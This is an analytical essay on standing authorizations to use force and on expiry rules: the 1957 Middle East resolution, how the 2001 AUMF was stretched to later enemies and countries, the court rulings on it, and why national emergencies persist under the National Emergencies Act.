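# Standing authorizations to use force that outlive their purpose, and what expiry rules can do about them

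## What is a standing authorization, and when does it become stale?

A standing authorization is permission to use a power repeatedly, without new approval each time, until the permission ends or someone withdraws it. Much of what armies and police forces do rests on such permissions. A legislature passes a statute that lets a president fight an enemy; a president declares an emergency and gains special powers; a commander tells a unit to guard a district until further notice. One decision then covers many later acts, which the people who made it do not see in advance.

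Standing authorizations are useful because no parliament could vote on every patrol. But a permission can stay in force after the circumstances that justified it have passed, and whoever holds it can go on using it, sometimes for ends that nobody had in mind at the start. The best-known American example is the authorization for use of military force (AUMF, a statute permitting the president to use the armed forces) that Congress passed after September 11, 2001, and that later presidents applied to other wars. The same problem could arise with armed machines acting under a standing order, and in the worst case someone could use such an order to seize power at home.

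### One act or many

A discrete authorization is permission for one identifiable act. The clearest example is the permissive action link, a coded lock inside or attached to a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it until someone enters a prescribed code. A crew that has the weapon, knows how it works and wants to fire it still can't, because the circuitry that prepares the weapon for arming stays off without the code. Somebody outside the crew provides the code at the time of use, so that person can ask what is about to happen, where and why.

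An officer who orders soldiers to guard a bridge and stop armed men from crossing it approves thousands of later acts at once, including each challenge, each search and possibly each shot. Nobody at headquarters judges these acts individually. The soldier at the bridge compares what he sees with what the order allows, months after the officer last thought about it. The guard also continues by default, even if headquarters forgets about the bridge.

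The person who approves a standing order has to guess at future circumstances, unlike the person who releases a code, who can look at current ones. In practice, commanders mix the two by requiring discrete approvals within a standing one. For example, an officer can order a standing patrol but still require soldiers to radio for permission before opening fire.

### The six parts of a grant

Any grant of power to use force has to settle six matters: who may act, against whom, where, for what purpose, until when, and who may renew or revoke the grant. The holder is the person or office entitled to use the power. The renewer is the person or body whose decision keeps the grant in force past its expiry date. The default is whether the grant continues or ends if nobody acts. Drafters often leave one of the six matters blank or vague, and that is where a holder can most easily stretch the grant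 later, because no wording rules out the new use.

A short statute from the Cold War makes a good test case. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower announced the Eisenhower Doctrine, a pledge of economic and military aid to Middle Eastern states under threat from international communism (Martin Kramer, *Lebanon 1958*, 2025). Congress debated the accompanying resolution for months before passing it, and some members doubted the wisdom of giving the president a blank check to commit troops, according to American Foreign Relations' *The Eisenhower doctrine*. The terms of the resolution, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 85-7* (1957), fit into a small table.

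| Part of the grant | What Congress wrote |
|---|---|
| Who may act | The president, if he "determines the necessity thereof" |
| Against whom | An armed aggressor from "any country controlled by international communism" |
| Where | "the general area of the Middle East" |
| For what purpose | To help a nation that requests assistance, and so to preserve the independence and integrity of the region's nations |
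| Until when | No date; until the president determines that conditions have made peace and security in the region "reasonably assured" |
| Who may renew or revoke | Nobody needs to renew it; the president can end it by that determination, and both houses of Congress can end it earlier by concurrent resolution |

Congress did not set boundaries for "the general area" or list the countries in it, so the phrase can be read broadly or narrowly. The enemy is even less clearly defined. Sen. Mike Lee and three colleagues moved to repeal the law in July 2026. Sen. Mike Lee's *Lee, Kaine, Paul, and Merkley Introduce Bipartisan Repeal of 1957 Authorization* (2026) describes the law's aim as combating the influence of the Soviet Union, but the words "Soviet Union" do not appear in the statute. Readers in 1957 could infer which country was meant, but readers today cannot, and a president who wanted to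 use the law could name another country, such as China, which a communist party governs. A careful lawyer would reply that "controlled by international communism" presupposes a movement with a directing center, and that no such movement is left. That seems the better reading, but the president alone makes the first determination.

The law's wording leaves some doubt about whether it authorizes force. Congress wrote that the president "is authorized" to run military assistance programs, but about troops it wrote only that the United States "is prepared to use armed forces". Read strictly, the second phrase declares readiness without granting authority. Members of Congress today still treat the law as an AUMF.

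Congress was stricter about money than about troops. The same statute let the president spend up to $200 million on aid, but only during the rest of fiscal year 1957, and not until fifteen days after the relevant committees had received a report on the purpose, the recipient country and the source of the funds. The drafters knew how to write a time limit and a prior check, but they included neither for troops. They did require a report to Congress every January and July. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, Congress changed that schedule to "whenever appropriate" in 1961. This removed the only fixed occasion on which anyone had to revisit the law.

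The weakest part of the 1957 law is how it ends. Rep. Tom Cole, a Republican who had worked on war powers for years, urged Congress to put a sunset (a provision that ends a law unless Congress renews it) into every future authorization. His speech, in the Congressional Record's *Repeal of Joint Resolution to Promote Peace and Stability* (2021), allowed for either a firm date or a trigger that operates once the forces have met clear and specific objectives. The 1957 law has a trigger of sorts, but its objective is peace in the Middle East, which may never come, and the president, who would lose the power, decides whether it has. A firm date doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, and Rep. Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, proposed one in May 2026 for the war with Iran. His draft authorization would have run until July 30.

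The other way to end the 1957 law is by concurrent resolution. When the law was passed, this seemed to require only simple majorities in both houses, even if the president objected. In 1983, however, the Supreme Court ruled that such a resolution must go to the president for signature or veto before it has legal effect. When both houses passed a concurrent resolution against the Iran war in June 2026, the Khaleej Times's *US Senate passes war powers resolution to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* (2026) cited the ruling and reported that legal experts consider the question unsettled for war powers. If the ruling applies to the 1957 clause, Congress can end the law only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

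The KSL news report *Sen. Mike Lee spearheads effort to repeal the country's oldest military authorization* says that an AUMF stays in force until Congress explicitly repeals it. This is wrong about the 1957 statute, which provides two other ways for the authorization to end. In practice, though, it will probably last until Congress repeals it, because one of those ways depends on the holder of the authorization and the other may have had no force since 1983.

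### When a grant is stale

A standing authorization is stale when it is still in force after the circumstances that justified it have ended. Staleness therefore depends on a legal question and a factual one, and both have fairly clear answers for the 1957 resolution.

The authorization still appears to be in force. Its force clause remained in the U.S. Code's *Military assistance; use of armed forces*, in a copy last checked for updates on September 10, 2026. The House passed a repeal bill, *H.R. 3283* (2021), on June 29, 2021, by 366 to 46, but it never became law. Barrett and Rep. Jared Golden, a Democrat from Maine, renewed the repeal effort in April 2026 with the *Cold War Military Force Repeal Act* (2026), which went to the Foreign Affairs Committee. The Senate's *Cold War Military Force Repeal Act* (2026) followed on July 30 and went to the Foreign Relations Committee.

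The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In the 2021 debate Rep. Gregory Meeks, then chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, based his case for repeal on that fact, and no member defended the law. Only Cole qualified the argument, granting that communism obviously remains in the world but adding that it no longer drives most threats to the United States, least of all in the Middle East. Whether the reason for a law has ended is a judgment about facts, and reasonable people can date the end differently, but for this law every plausible date is decades ago.

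Staleness is easily confused with other faults that need different remedies. Suppose Congress had authorized Eisenhower in 1957 to conquer an oil-producing state that had attacked nobody. That authorization would have been unlawful from its first day. An expiry date might have shortened the harm, but the proper remedy would have been to strike the authorization down.

Or suppose Eisenhower had cited the actual resolution and sent troops to a country that had never asked for them. The resolution required a request, so the order would have exceeded the authorization even if the authorization was recent. An expiry rule does nothing against such an order, but a court, a Congress willing to act, or officers who refuse to carry it out can help.

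Age alone does not make an authorization stale. In 1970 the resolution was thirteen years old, but the Soviet Union was arming states in the region. The danger that had prompted the resolution was still there, even if someone could think the law unwise or badly drafted. A recent authorization can also go stale. Permission to rescue hostages, for example, is stale once the hostages are home.

Sources disagree about whether the 1957 law was ever used. The senators said in their 2026 statement that nobody had ever invoked it, and Rep. Michael McCaul told the House the same in 2021. But American Foreign Relations counts several invocations of the Eisenhower Doctrine within two years, and Kramer writes that President Camille Chamoun of Lebanon formally invoked the doctrine in July 1958 when he asked for American troops, who came and stayed until October. Distinguishing the policy from the statute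 resolves most of the disagreement. A foreign president can appeal to an American policy without any American president relying on the law to use force, and the senators' claim makes most sense if it concerns the law.

Lebanon is still a useful case because the facts fit the statute so badly. Chamoun's opponents were Muslims and Arab nationalists backed by Gamal Abdel Nasser's United Arab Republic, and they were hard to describe as armed aggression from a country under communist control. If the resolution was the legal ground for the landing, it was first stretched sixteen months after Congress passed it, when the Cold War was in full swing and the resolution was not yet stale.

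### Carry-over

Carry-over is the use of an existing authorization for a new purpose, target, place or commander without a new grant. It can happen while an authorization is still fresh, as the Lebanon case suggests, and a stale authorization may remain in force for decades without being carried over.

The 2001 AUMF is known for being used in new places. The New Republic's *Senate Votes to Repeal Iraq War Authorizations, 20 Years After U.S. Invasion* lists thirteen countries, from Afghanistan to the Philippines, where presidents have used it to justify American action, and the list is incomplete. The 2002 authorization for the invasion of Iraq was applied to a new target in January 2020, when President Trump relied on it to justify killing Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, as The Hill reported. That case also shows the limits of careful drafting, because Congress had named Iraq in the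 law and it was still used against an officer of another state.

The 1957 law can also illustrate a new purpose. Congress wanted to defend countries against attack from outside. If a president used the law to protect a friendly government from its own citizens, the place would be the same and the wording of the request might be too, but the force would serve a different purpose.

Carry-over to a new commander is harder to picture. It would happen if a general, or a politician with no valid claim to the presidency, took control of a headquarters and kept issuing orders under an authorization that units still had on file. The passing of the 1957 power to Eisenhower's twelve successors doesn't count, because Congress gave that power to the office.

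Members of Congress who want to repeal old authorizations are mostly worried about carry-over. McCaul warned against leaving the 1957 law on the shelf for "a creative President to dust off and put to unexpected use". His own side conceded that repeal would affect no current operation, so the law does no identifiable harm today. But it gives each president an option to use force without requiring anything of him in return, and Congress very rarely takes such options back. The repeal of the 1991 and 2002 Iraq authorizations in December 2025 was the first since Congress repealed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution in 1971, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). The House had voted to repeal the 2002 law in June 2021, but even with support in both parties, the repeal took another four and a half years to become law.

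The examples so far involve force used abroad, but force can also be used to take power at home. A coup is an unlawful seizure of state power, usually by people inside the state apparatus and usually with force or the threat of it. One example is the overthrow of the Iraqi monarchy on July 14, 1958, which frightened Chamoun into calling for help. In a self-coup, the person who seizes unlawful power already holds office, for instance a president who stays on after his last lawful term. Chamoun himself, by Kramer's account, had hinted at a second term that the Lebanese constitution did not allow, and then signaled that he would not run. Had he gone ahead, he would have exposed another gap in the 1957 resolution, because Congress required that a "nation" request assistance but did not specify who speaks for a nation whose president holds office unlawfully.

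An autonomous force consists of armed machines that select and engage targets, or patrol and guard, without a human decision for each action. Human soldiers under an old order can notice that the war is over, or that the person giving them orders by radio has no right to command them. Whether a machine can notice either depends on how its builders designed it.

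## How did a law passed after September 11 come to cover later wars?

The U.S. Congress's *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (AUMF, 2001) grants its authority in one sentence of about sixty words. It allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons that "he determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks of September 11, and against those who harbored them. The stated aim is to prevent further international terrorism against the United States by those nations, organizations or persons.

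Congress specified only two of the six parts of a grant, the holder (the president) and the purpose. It set no end date or place, and it named no enemies, not even al-Qaeda or the Taliban. The president never has to ask Congress to renew the grant, and Congress can end it only by passing another law, which he can veto. The House rejected a motion by Rep. John Tierney, a Massachusetts Democrat, to require a presidential report every sixty days, according to the Congressional Research Service's legislative history, *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007).

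A second provision of the 2001 AUMF has mattered almost as much as the first. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop the fighting after sixty days unless Congress authorizes it. Congress declared in the second provision that the AUMF counts as such an authorization, so the sixty-day limit doesn't apply to fighting against any enemy the AUMF covers, though the president must still report to Congress.

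The words "he determines" put the president in charge of deciding who was behind the attacks. Without them, a target's link to September 11 would be an ordinary question of fact that a court could claim to answer as well as the president. Congress did not ask him to publish his findings, support them with evidence or make them by a deadline. But he still has to find that a group is linked to the attacks, not just that it is dangerous. On a plain reading, this excludes an organization founded in 2010, since it cannot have planned or aided an attack in 2001.

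Congress chose that limit deliberately. The draft the White House sent on September 12 would also have let the president use force "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". Congressional leaders removed the phrase, and on September 14 the Senate passed the resolution by 98 to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, wrote in 2005 that minutes before the Senate vote the administration asked to insert "in the United States and" after "appropriate force", and that he refused. The Congressional Research Service notes that the official record of the debate does not contain this exchange, so the account rests on Daschle's word.

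### From the attackers to their allies' heirs

President George W. Bush first used the law against the two enemies everyone had in mind. He identified al-Qaeda as the group that carried out the attacks and the Taliban, who then governed Afghanistan, as its hosts. American forces went into Afghanistan on October 7, 2001. The law clearly covered both groups, because al-Qaeda had "committed" the attacks and the Taliban had "harbored" the attackers.

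The first real extension of the 2001 law was to "associated forces", a phrase that Congress did not use in it. The argument is that Congress authorized a war, and under the international law of war, a country may also fight any third party that joins its enemy in battle, because that party becomes a co-belligerent. On this reasoning, by authorizing war on al-Qaeda and the Taliban, Congress also authorized war on anyone who joined them. The Obama administration adopted this reasoning in a court brief of March 2009, which claimed power to detain people who belonged to, or substantially supported, al-Qaeda, the Taliban or associated forces. In *Obama's AUMF Legacy*, Bradley and Goldsmith (2017) treat the brief as a founding document of the later practice.

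The reasoning has some force, since it would be odd if Congress had let the president fight al-Qaeda but not a militia fighting alongside it. It is weaker because the rule developed for wars between states. In *Hamlily v. Obama* (2009), a federal judge defined a co-belligerent as a state that has become a "fully fledged belligerent fighting in association with one or more belligerent powers". The judge took this definition from a 2005 law review article, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Congressional Authorization and the War on Terrorism*, which took it from a 1959 textbook on land warfare. A state enters a war publicly, but an armed group may share al-Qaeda's slogans and use its trainers while fighting only its own government. Officials responded by requiring actual coordination with al-Qaeda or the Taliban. They said that shared goals or ideology would not suffice, according to the Congressional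 Research Service's April 2015 review, *2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*.

That requirement was easier to meet in Yemen than in Somalia. Officials regarded the Yemeni group, al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, as either part of al-Qaeda or associated with it, and they used the AUMF for strikes there. In Somalia, according to Bradley and Goldsmith, who cite the journalist Charlie Savage, the Pentagon's general counsel stopped a strike on al-Shabaab because the target lay beyond the outer bounds of "associated forces". He later changed his mind after seeing new intelligence. So the requirement did stop an operation once, but the executive branch, which held the power to use force, also employed the lawyer who enforced the requirement and supplied the intelligence that changed his mind.

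In the defense authorization act for 2012, ten years after the original vote, Congress endorsed the administration's position on detention, including its extension to "associated forces." That extension now has a statutory basis, at least for detention. This counts against the view that presidents simply took the power, because Congress had a chance to set a narrower limit and adopted the executive's instead.

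By early 2014, people who agreed on little else thought the law was becoming outdated. Daskal and Vladeck (2014) wrote that all sides seemed to accept that the groups most threatening to the United States were increasingly not those against whom Congress had authorized force. Under one proposal, from Robert Chesney, Jack Goldsmith, Matthew Waxman and Benjamin Wittes, Congress would have set general criteria and the executive would have had to identify each covered group through a formal administrative process. This would have settled one question the 2001 law left open. Congress did not adopt the proposal, and within months the executive made its largest extension of the law yet.

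The new enemy was Islamic State, which had seized much of Iraq and Syria. President Obama bombed it in the summer of 2014 on his own authority under Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. On September 10 he announced a sustained campaign to destroy the group, and at about that time he moved the legal basis to the 2001 AUMF, as Time's *The Other Forever War Anniversary* (2016) recounts. The change allowed the campaign to avoid the sixty-day limit it would have faced under Article II alone.

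The administration could not use the co-belligerent argument for Islamic State, because the group had split with al-Qaeda and nobody could claim that the two were fighting side by side. Instead, it argued that the 2001 AUMF covered Islamic State as the successor of al-Qaeda in Iraq, since the Bush administration had already cited the law for operations against al-Qaeda there. On this view, a group that the law covers stays covered after it splits from its parent organization and changes its name.

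This reasoning has some sense to it, since otherwise any enemy could escape an authorization by renaming itself. But al-Qaeda in Iraq did not exist when Congress voted, as El Espectador's *El legado del 11-S* (2026) points out. Its successor, Islamic State, was therefore linked to September 11 through a group that had joined al-Qaeda only after the attacks. The Congressional Research Service also saw a possible break with the earlier interpretation in the reasons for the campaign against Islamic State. Before 2014, officials had said that outside Afghanistan they used the AUMF only against imminent threats to the United States. The new campaign seemed to be based as much on stabilizing Iraq and the region and supporting moderate Syrian rebels as on countering such threats.

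Obama asked Congress for a specific authorization against Islamic State in February 2015 while maintaining that he didn't need one. Congress never passed it. Members could avoid a hard vote because the operation was going ahead anyway, and this is one way a standing authorization weakens Congress.

The latest extension was geographical. On December 25, 2025, American forces struck two Islamic State sites in Sokoto State, Nigeria, with the Nigerian government's consent, and the White House later cited the 2001 AUMF. To connect those sites to September 11, a lawyer has to link the attackers to a group that joined them later, that group to its breakaway successor, and the successor to its followers on another continent. Each extension looks modest compared with the one before it, but the last is very far from the text Congress passed.

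### What the courts decided and what they left alone

Most rulings on the AUMF concern prisoners, because a prisoner can petition a judge. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court considered the case of Yaser Hamdi, an American whom the military held as an enemy fighter after his capture in Afghanistan. Five justices agreed that the AUMF authorized his detention, although the law does not mention detention. A different majority held that he must have a chance to contest the facts before a neutral decision maker. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor limited the power to the duration of active hostilities and warned that this understanding "may unravel" if the conflict proved entirely unlike earlier wars.

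Two years later, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the Court held that the law did not authorize military commissions that violated the Uniform Code of Military Justice and the Geneva Conventions (Bomboy, *Looking Back*, National Constitution Center, 2026). In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the justices ruled that the Guantánamo prisoners had a constitutional right to have a judge review their detention, but did not say what substantive law the judge should apply. Lower courts had to decide that, and over the next few years they largely accepted the government's formula, which included associated forces.

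The most important ruling for the problem of stale authorizations came from the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Al-Maqaleh v. Hagel* (2013), the court called the end of an armed conflict "a question left exclusively to the political branches". Courts responded in various ways to the detainees' broader challenges, but Bradley and Goldsmith found that they always agreed with the Obama administration in the end. O'Connor's limit, that the power ends when the war ends, therefore has little effect in practice, because the president, who holds the power, has most of the say over when the war ends, along with a Congress that prefers not to vote.

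Courts did even less to limit killing. In 2010 a judge dismissed a suit over the targeting of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American in Yemen, and in 2014 another dismissed a wrongful-death suit. In 2016, *Smith v. Obama* challenged the law's extension to Islamic State. The government asked the judge to dismiss the case because the question was political, the plaintiff lacked standing (a personal injury that a court could remedy), and the United States was immune from suit. A judge could accept any of these arguments without deciding whether the 2001 law covers Islamic State.

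Executive branch lawyers also applied the statute inside the United States, despite the wording Daschle says he kept out. The government captured and detained José Padilla, an American citizen, on American soil, and the Supreme Court dismissed his petition in 2004 on jurisdictional grounds. The Bush administration also cited the AUMF to justify wiretapping without approval from the special court Congress had set up for such surveillance. A district court held in 2006 that the AUMF gave no such power, but an appeals court vacated the ruling the following year because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Both uses clearly extended the authorization to a new place, and partly to a new purpose. Because both cases ended on procedural grounds, the courts did not settle how far a foreign war authorization reaches inside the country.

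### Why the counts of countries differ

The most careful count comes from Brown University's Costs of War project. Its paper *The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Savell 2021) found that the executive had cited the law for operations in 22 countries. The New Republic's incomplete list had 13. The project also counted 85 countries in which the United States carried out what it called counterterrorism operations from 2018 to 2020 alone.

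The figures of 22 and 85 differ mostly because they count different things. For the smaller figure, Savell counted the places for which presidents cited the AUMF in the reports they must send Congress when troops are in hostilities or about to be. The larger figure includes every operation that the government labeled counterterrorism, whatever its legal basis and whether or not anyone fired a shot.

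The count of 22 countries is uncertain, and probably too low as a measure of where Americans fought. Presidents have reported operations in whole regions, or "on the high seas", without naming countries. Savell found clear evidence of hostilities in Mali and Tunisia, but neither country appears in the citations. The executive had reported only support for counterterrorism in Niger, and cited the AUMF there after a 2017 ambush killed four American soldiers and made the mission public. The reports also don't give the number of operations in each country, so a country with a single raid counts the same as one with a war of several years. Anyone deciding whether to renew the authorization would therefore have a poor record of its use.

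Congress has since required a yearly report on the legal basis for using force. The edition for 2025, the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, reports "No change" to the AUMF's scope, to the list of groups against which the president may use force, or to the criteria for adding more, but it contradicts itself about individual operations.

| Operation in 2025 | Authority in the opening summary | Authority in the separate entry |
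|---|---|---|
| Detention at Guantánamo Bay | 2001 AUMF | No entry |
| Iraq and Syria, against Islamic State and al-Qaeda | Article II | 2001 AUMF |
| Nigeria, against Islamic State | Article II | 2001 AUMF |
| Somalia | Article II | "No change" |
| Yemen, against the Houthis | Article II | Article II |
| Iran, three nuclear sites | Article II | Article II |
| Suspected drug boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific | Article II | Article II |

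According to the summary, the president used the 2001 AUMF in 2025 only to hold prisoners, but according to the entries, he also used it to fight in at least three countries. The entries are more specific and probably closer to what government lawyers believe. Officials described the same strikes under two different authorities within three pages, which suggests that they did not think the choice mattered much.

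### Why Congress repealed two authorizations and kept the third

The 2002 authorization for Iraq also outlived its original purpose. Congress passed it to deal with "the continuing threat posed by Iraq", meaning Saddam Hussein's government, and set no expiry date. American troops left in December 2011, and the Congressional Research Service noted an argument that the law had no force after that. Obama still cited it in 2014, along with the 2001 law, for the campaign against Islamic State, and Trump cited it again for the killing of Soleimani in 2020.

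In September 2025 the House voted 261 to 167 to attach the repeal of the 1991 and 2002 authorizations to the annual defense bill, with 49 Republicans in favor, Common Dreams reported. The Senate added a repeal to its own version by unanimous consent. Earlier attempts had failed partly because the repeal never appeared in both versions at once, according to an account published by ArcaMax (2025). This time it did, and Trump signed the bill on December 18. In his first term he had threatened to veto a repeal of the 2002 law, but he made no public comment on this one.

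The president had little reason to object to the repeal. American forces kept operating in Iraq and Syria afterward, and the White House reported that they did so under the 2001 AUMF. The repeal ended no missions and freed no prisoners. The 1991 authorization mattered even less, since the war it covered ended that same year.

Repealing the 2001 law would remove the executive's legal basis for the detentions at Guantánamo and, according to the more specific entries in the White House report, for current operations against Islamic State. Reps. Pramila Jayapal and Thomas Massie introduced a repeal bill in December 2025. In a statement quoted by Roll Call, Jayapal cited Trump's threats of force in Nigeria and the boat strikes as reasons for repeal. The Nigerian strikes followed that same month. The bill had not progressed through the House by September 10, 2026, when Bomboy confirmed that the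 law was still in force. Task & Purpose, a military news site, put the chances of repeal soon at "slim to none".

Congress can repeal an authorization once nobody is using it. While a president still relies on it, Congress would have to take a power away from him and probably override his veto. The authorizations most open to new uses are therefore the hardest to repeal. This is the best argument for setting an end date when the authorization is first passed, because the president still needs Congress's vote then.

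### Would it matter if the law ended?

Some people who helped run the wars are now dissatisfied with the law. Alberto Gonzales, White House counsel in September 2001, told an audience in Aspen in June 2026 that he was "stunned" that presidents still relied on it. "I think it should sunset," he said, adding that a president who faces a new threat should make a new case to Congress. Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's top lawyer under Obama, agreed in principle, according to Reason's *'Scrap It and Start All Over'* (2026). He recalled a member of Congress telling him that an authority is almost impossible to take back once it has been granted. Dixon (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, goes further, calling for outright repeal and arguing that successive administrations have stretched the law beyond any reasonable interpretation to wage a worldwide war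 with no end in sight.

In *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, Goldsmith (2026), a Harvard law professor who co-wrote the 2005 article on co-belligerents, does not deny that the law has been stretched, but he thinks it matters much less than it once did. He gives four reasons: the United States has almost stopped detaining people, some of the terrorist threats have faded, presidents have developed substitute theories under Article II, and Congress has approved the fighting by other means.

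The first two reasons are accurate, but they support repeal at least as well as they support indifference. Guantánamo once held about 780 men and now holds 15, by El Espectador's count. If the prisoners are nearly gone and the threats have faded, the authorization has outlived its purpose, or nearly has, and a later president could still put it to a new use, as happened with the 1957 law.

Goldsmith's (2021) more serious argument was that narrowing the AUMFs would still leave a president free to order strikes under Article II. His example was President Biden's bombing of Iran-backed militias in eastern Syria in February 2021, for which Biden cited no statute. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, recognizes one limit on this power, which is that the president needs prior approval from Congress if the expected "nature, scope, and duration"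 of an operation amount to war. But Goldsmith (2026), in *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, knew of no case in which the office had used that test to tell a president no, and courts have not intervened.

Presidents have also gotten around the War Powers Act's sixty-day limit. In 1999, President Clinton bombed Kosovo for two weeks past it. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that bombing Libya did not count as "hostilities" because the mission was limited and American forces faced little exposure. In *Decades of presidents ignored Congress, War Powers Act*, Feldman (2026) argues that this made it possible for any president to wage war from the air, and he sees the attack on Iran in February 2026 as the result. If low risk to American troops exempts an operation from the limit, a president could use unmanned weapons indefinitely without Congress's approval.

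Goldsmith's last reason is congressional approval. *Congress's Intimate Involvement in Managing the Forever War* (Goldsmith, 2023) argues that Congress has long managed the fighting through appropriations, further authorizations, reporting requirements and oversight, and is sometimes more hawkish than the president. Congress has therefore been more active since its 2001 vote than is commonly assumed. It could also change a mission when it wanted to. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), Goldsmith gave the examples of Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993, where conditions on funding forced presidents to alter course.

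Funding a war is different from authorizing it. Under the War Powers Resolution, no one may infer authority for hostilities from an appropriation unless it specifically authorizes them and states that it does. The rule has a practical basis, since a member voting on the defense budget votes on salaries, pensions, ships and the war together, and can't reject the war without rejecting the rest. Vladeck (2024), in *Justice Breyer and the AUMF*, describes Congress as "acquiescing" in a drift of war powers to the executive, which seems fairer than saying that Congress authorized the later wars. Members knew about the wars, funded them and mostly did not object, but few ever had to vote on whether a law about September 11 covered Islamic State.

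Repeal would therefore do less than its supporters hope, but more than Goldsmith's summary suggests. Common Dreams' *New Analysis Reveals Why Repealing 2001 AUMF Will Not Be Enough* (2021) quotes Savell, who supports repeal, conceding that it would not end the war on terror by itself. Repeal could even loosen one limit on the president. Lawfare's *Reactions to Foreign Relations Committee Hearing on the AUMF* points out that the AUMF, though broad, ties force to certain enemies, while a president relying on Article II alone can act against a wider range of threats. The same commentary notes that Article II may be a weaker legal basis for detention. The AUMF's expiry would probably make the most difference there.

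Expiry dates in both the 2001 and 2002 authorizations would probably have forced a decision about a long war against Islamic State without preventing the first strike. Suppose the 2001 authorization had expired at the end of 2013 and Congress had not renewed it. Obama could still have started bombing Islamic State in the summer of 2014, because he started under Article II. In September he could have turned to the 2002 Iraq authorization, which he cited anyway, although a law about the threat posed by Iraq was weak support for a campaign in Syria. If that law had expired too, he would have had neither statute to rely on, and the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit would have applied. He could then have asked Congress for authorization, stopped, or repeated his argument from Libya that the bombing did not count as "hostilities". That argument would have been hard to defend for a much larger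 campaign that officials expected to last years, so Congress would probably have had to vote on the new enemy.

How much an expiry date achieves depends on what other legal authority the president has. After the 2002 law ended, operations in Iraq and Syria continued under the 2001 law. If that law ended too, a president would probably justify many of them under Article II of the Constitution. The president would also keep powers granted by other statutes, including those Bush activated by declaring a national emergency in September 2001.

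## Why do temporary emergencies last for decades?

In American law, a national emergency is a presidential declaration that makes special statutory powers available. Congress wrote those powers into many separate laws over the past century, for moments when it might not be able to act fast enough itself. President George W. Bush's declaration of September 14, 2001, is still in force, and it is far from the oldest. Congress had already tried to solve the problem of endless emergencies in 1976.

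In 1973 a special Senate committee led by Democrat Frank Church and Republican Charles Mathias surveyed emergency powers and found four emergencies still in force. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one in March 1933, during a run on the banks, and Harry Truman another in December 1950, during the Korean War. Richard Nixon had added one over a postal strike in 1970 and one over the balance of payments in 1971. The committee's report, *Emergency Powers Statutes*, counted 470 provisions of federal law that these declarations kept available.

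Roosevelt had used the oldest of the four to close the banks and stop people from hoarding gold. In April 1940, the day after Germany invaded Denmark and Norway, he amended a foreign exchange order issued under that emergency to freeze both countries' assets in the United States and keep them out of German hands. Few people would object to the result, and Congress ratified it within a month. But it was a clear case of carry-over, because an emergency declared over a bank run in 1933 had become a legal ground for economic warfare in 1940. In 1968, Lyndon Johnson similarly used Truman's Korean War emergency to limit American companies' investment abroad.

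Each of these emergencies continued by default until a president ended it, and presidents have little reason to give up powers they might want later.

### The National Emergencies Act

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to change that default. The Act ended the powers based on the four old emergencies after two years and set out a procedure for new ones.

A president declares an emergency by issuing a proclamation or executive order, sending it to Congress and publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The National Emergencies Act does not define "emergency", so the president decides whether there is one. The declaration has no legal effect until he names the provisions of law he intends to use (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026). But he can add provisions years later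 in another order, without declaring a new emergency.

An emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the ninety days before, the president publishes a notice that it will continue and sends the notice to Congress. The notice can be just a few sentences long. He doesn't have to present evidence or get anyone's agreement, and he can renew as often as he likes. So Congress changed the default from continuing to ending, but it let the president, who holds the emergency powers, decide whether to renew them.

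Congress also required each house to meet every six months during an emergency to consider a vote on ending it. If neither house votes, the emergency continues, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 1987 in a case about the trade embargo on Nicaragua. Neither house held a vote on ending an emergency until 2019. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* describes the requirement as a duty to renew emergencies every six months, which would be a much stronger check than the one Congress enacted.

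Under the original Act, Congress could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, without the president's signature, as in the 1957 law on the Middle East. The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha* removed that option and put the 1957 clause in doubt. An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed a student visa, but the House of Representatives overruled the judge by passing a resolution on its own, as immigration law allowed. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Two weeks later, it applied the same reasoning to resolutions passed by both houses but not presented to the president.

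Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, whereas 218 and 51 were enough before the amendment. A president can therefore keep an emergency with the support of 34 senators, even if the whole House opposes him. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls the two-thirds requirement effectively insurmountable. The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'*, so they can bring resolutions to the floor and pass them from January 3, 2027, but they would still need many Republicans to override a veto.

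### The record since 1976

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, with the orders and notices that extended or ended each one. The declarations fall into five groups based on those orders and notices.

| Status in June 2026 | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| In force | 47 |
| Declared in 2024 or 2025, with no renewal or end on record | 6 |
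| Ended by a president | 32 |
| Ended by Congress | 1 |
| Lapsed, or apparently lapsed, because nobody renewed them | 5 |

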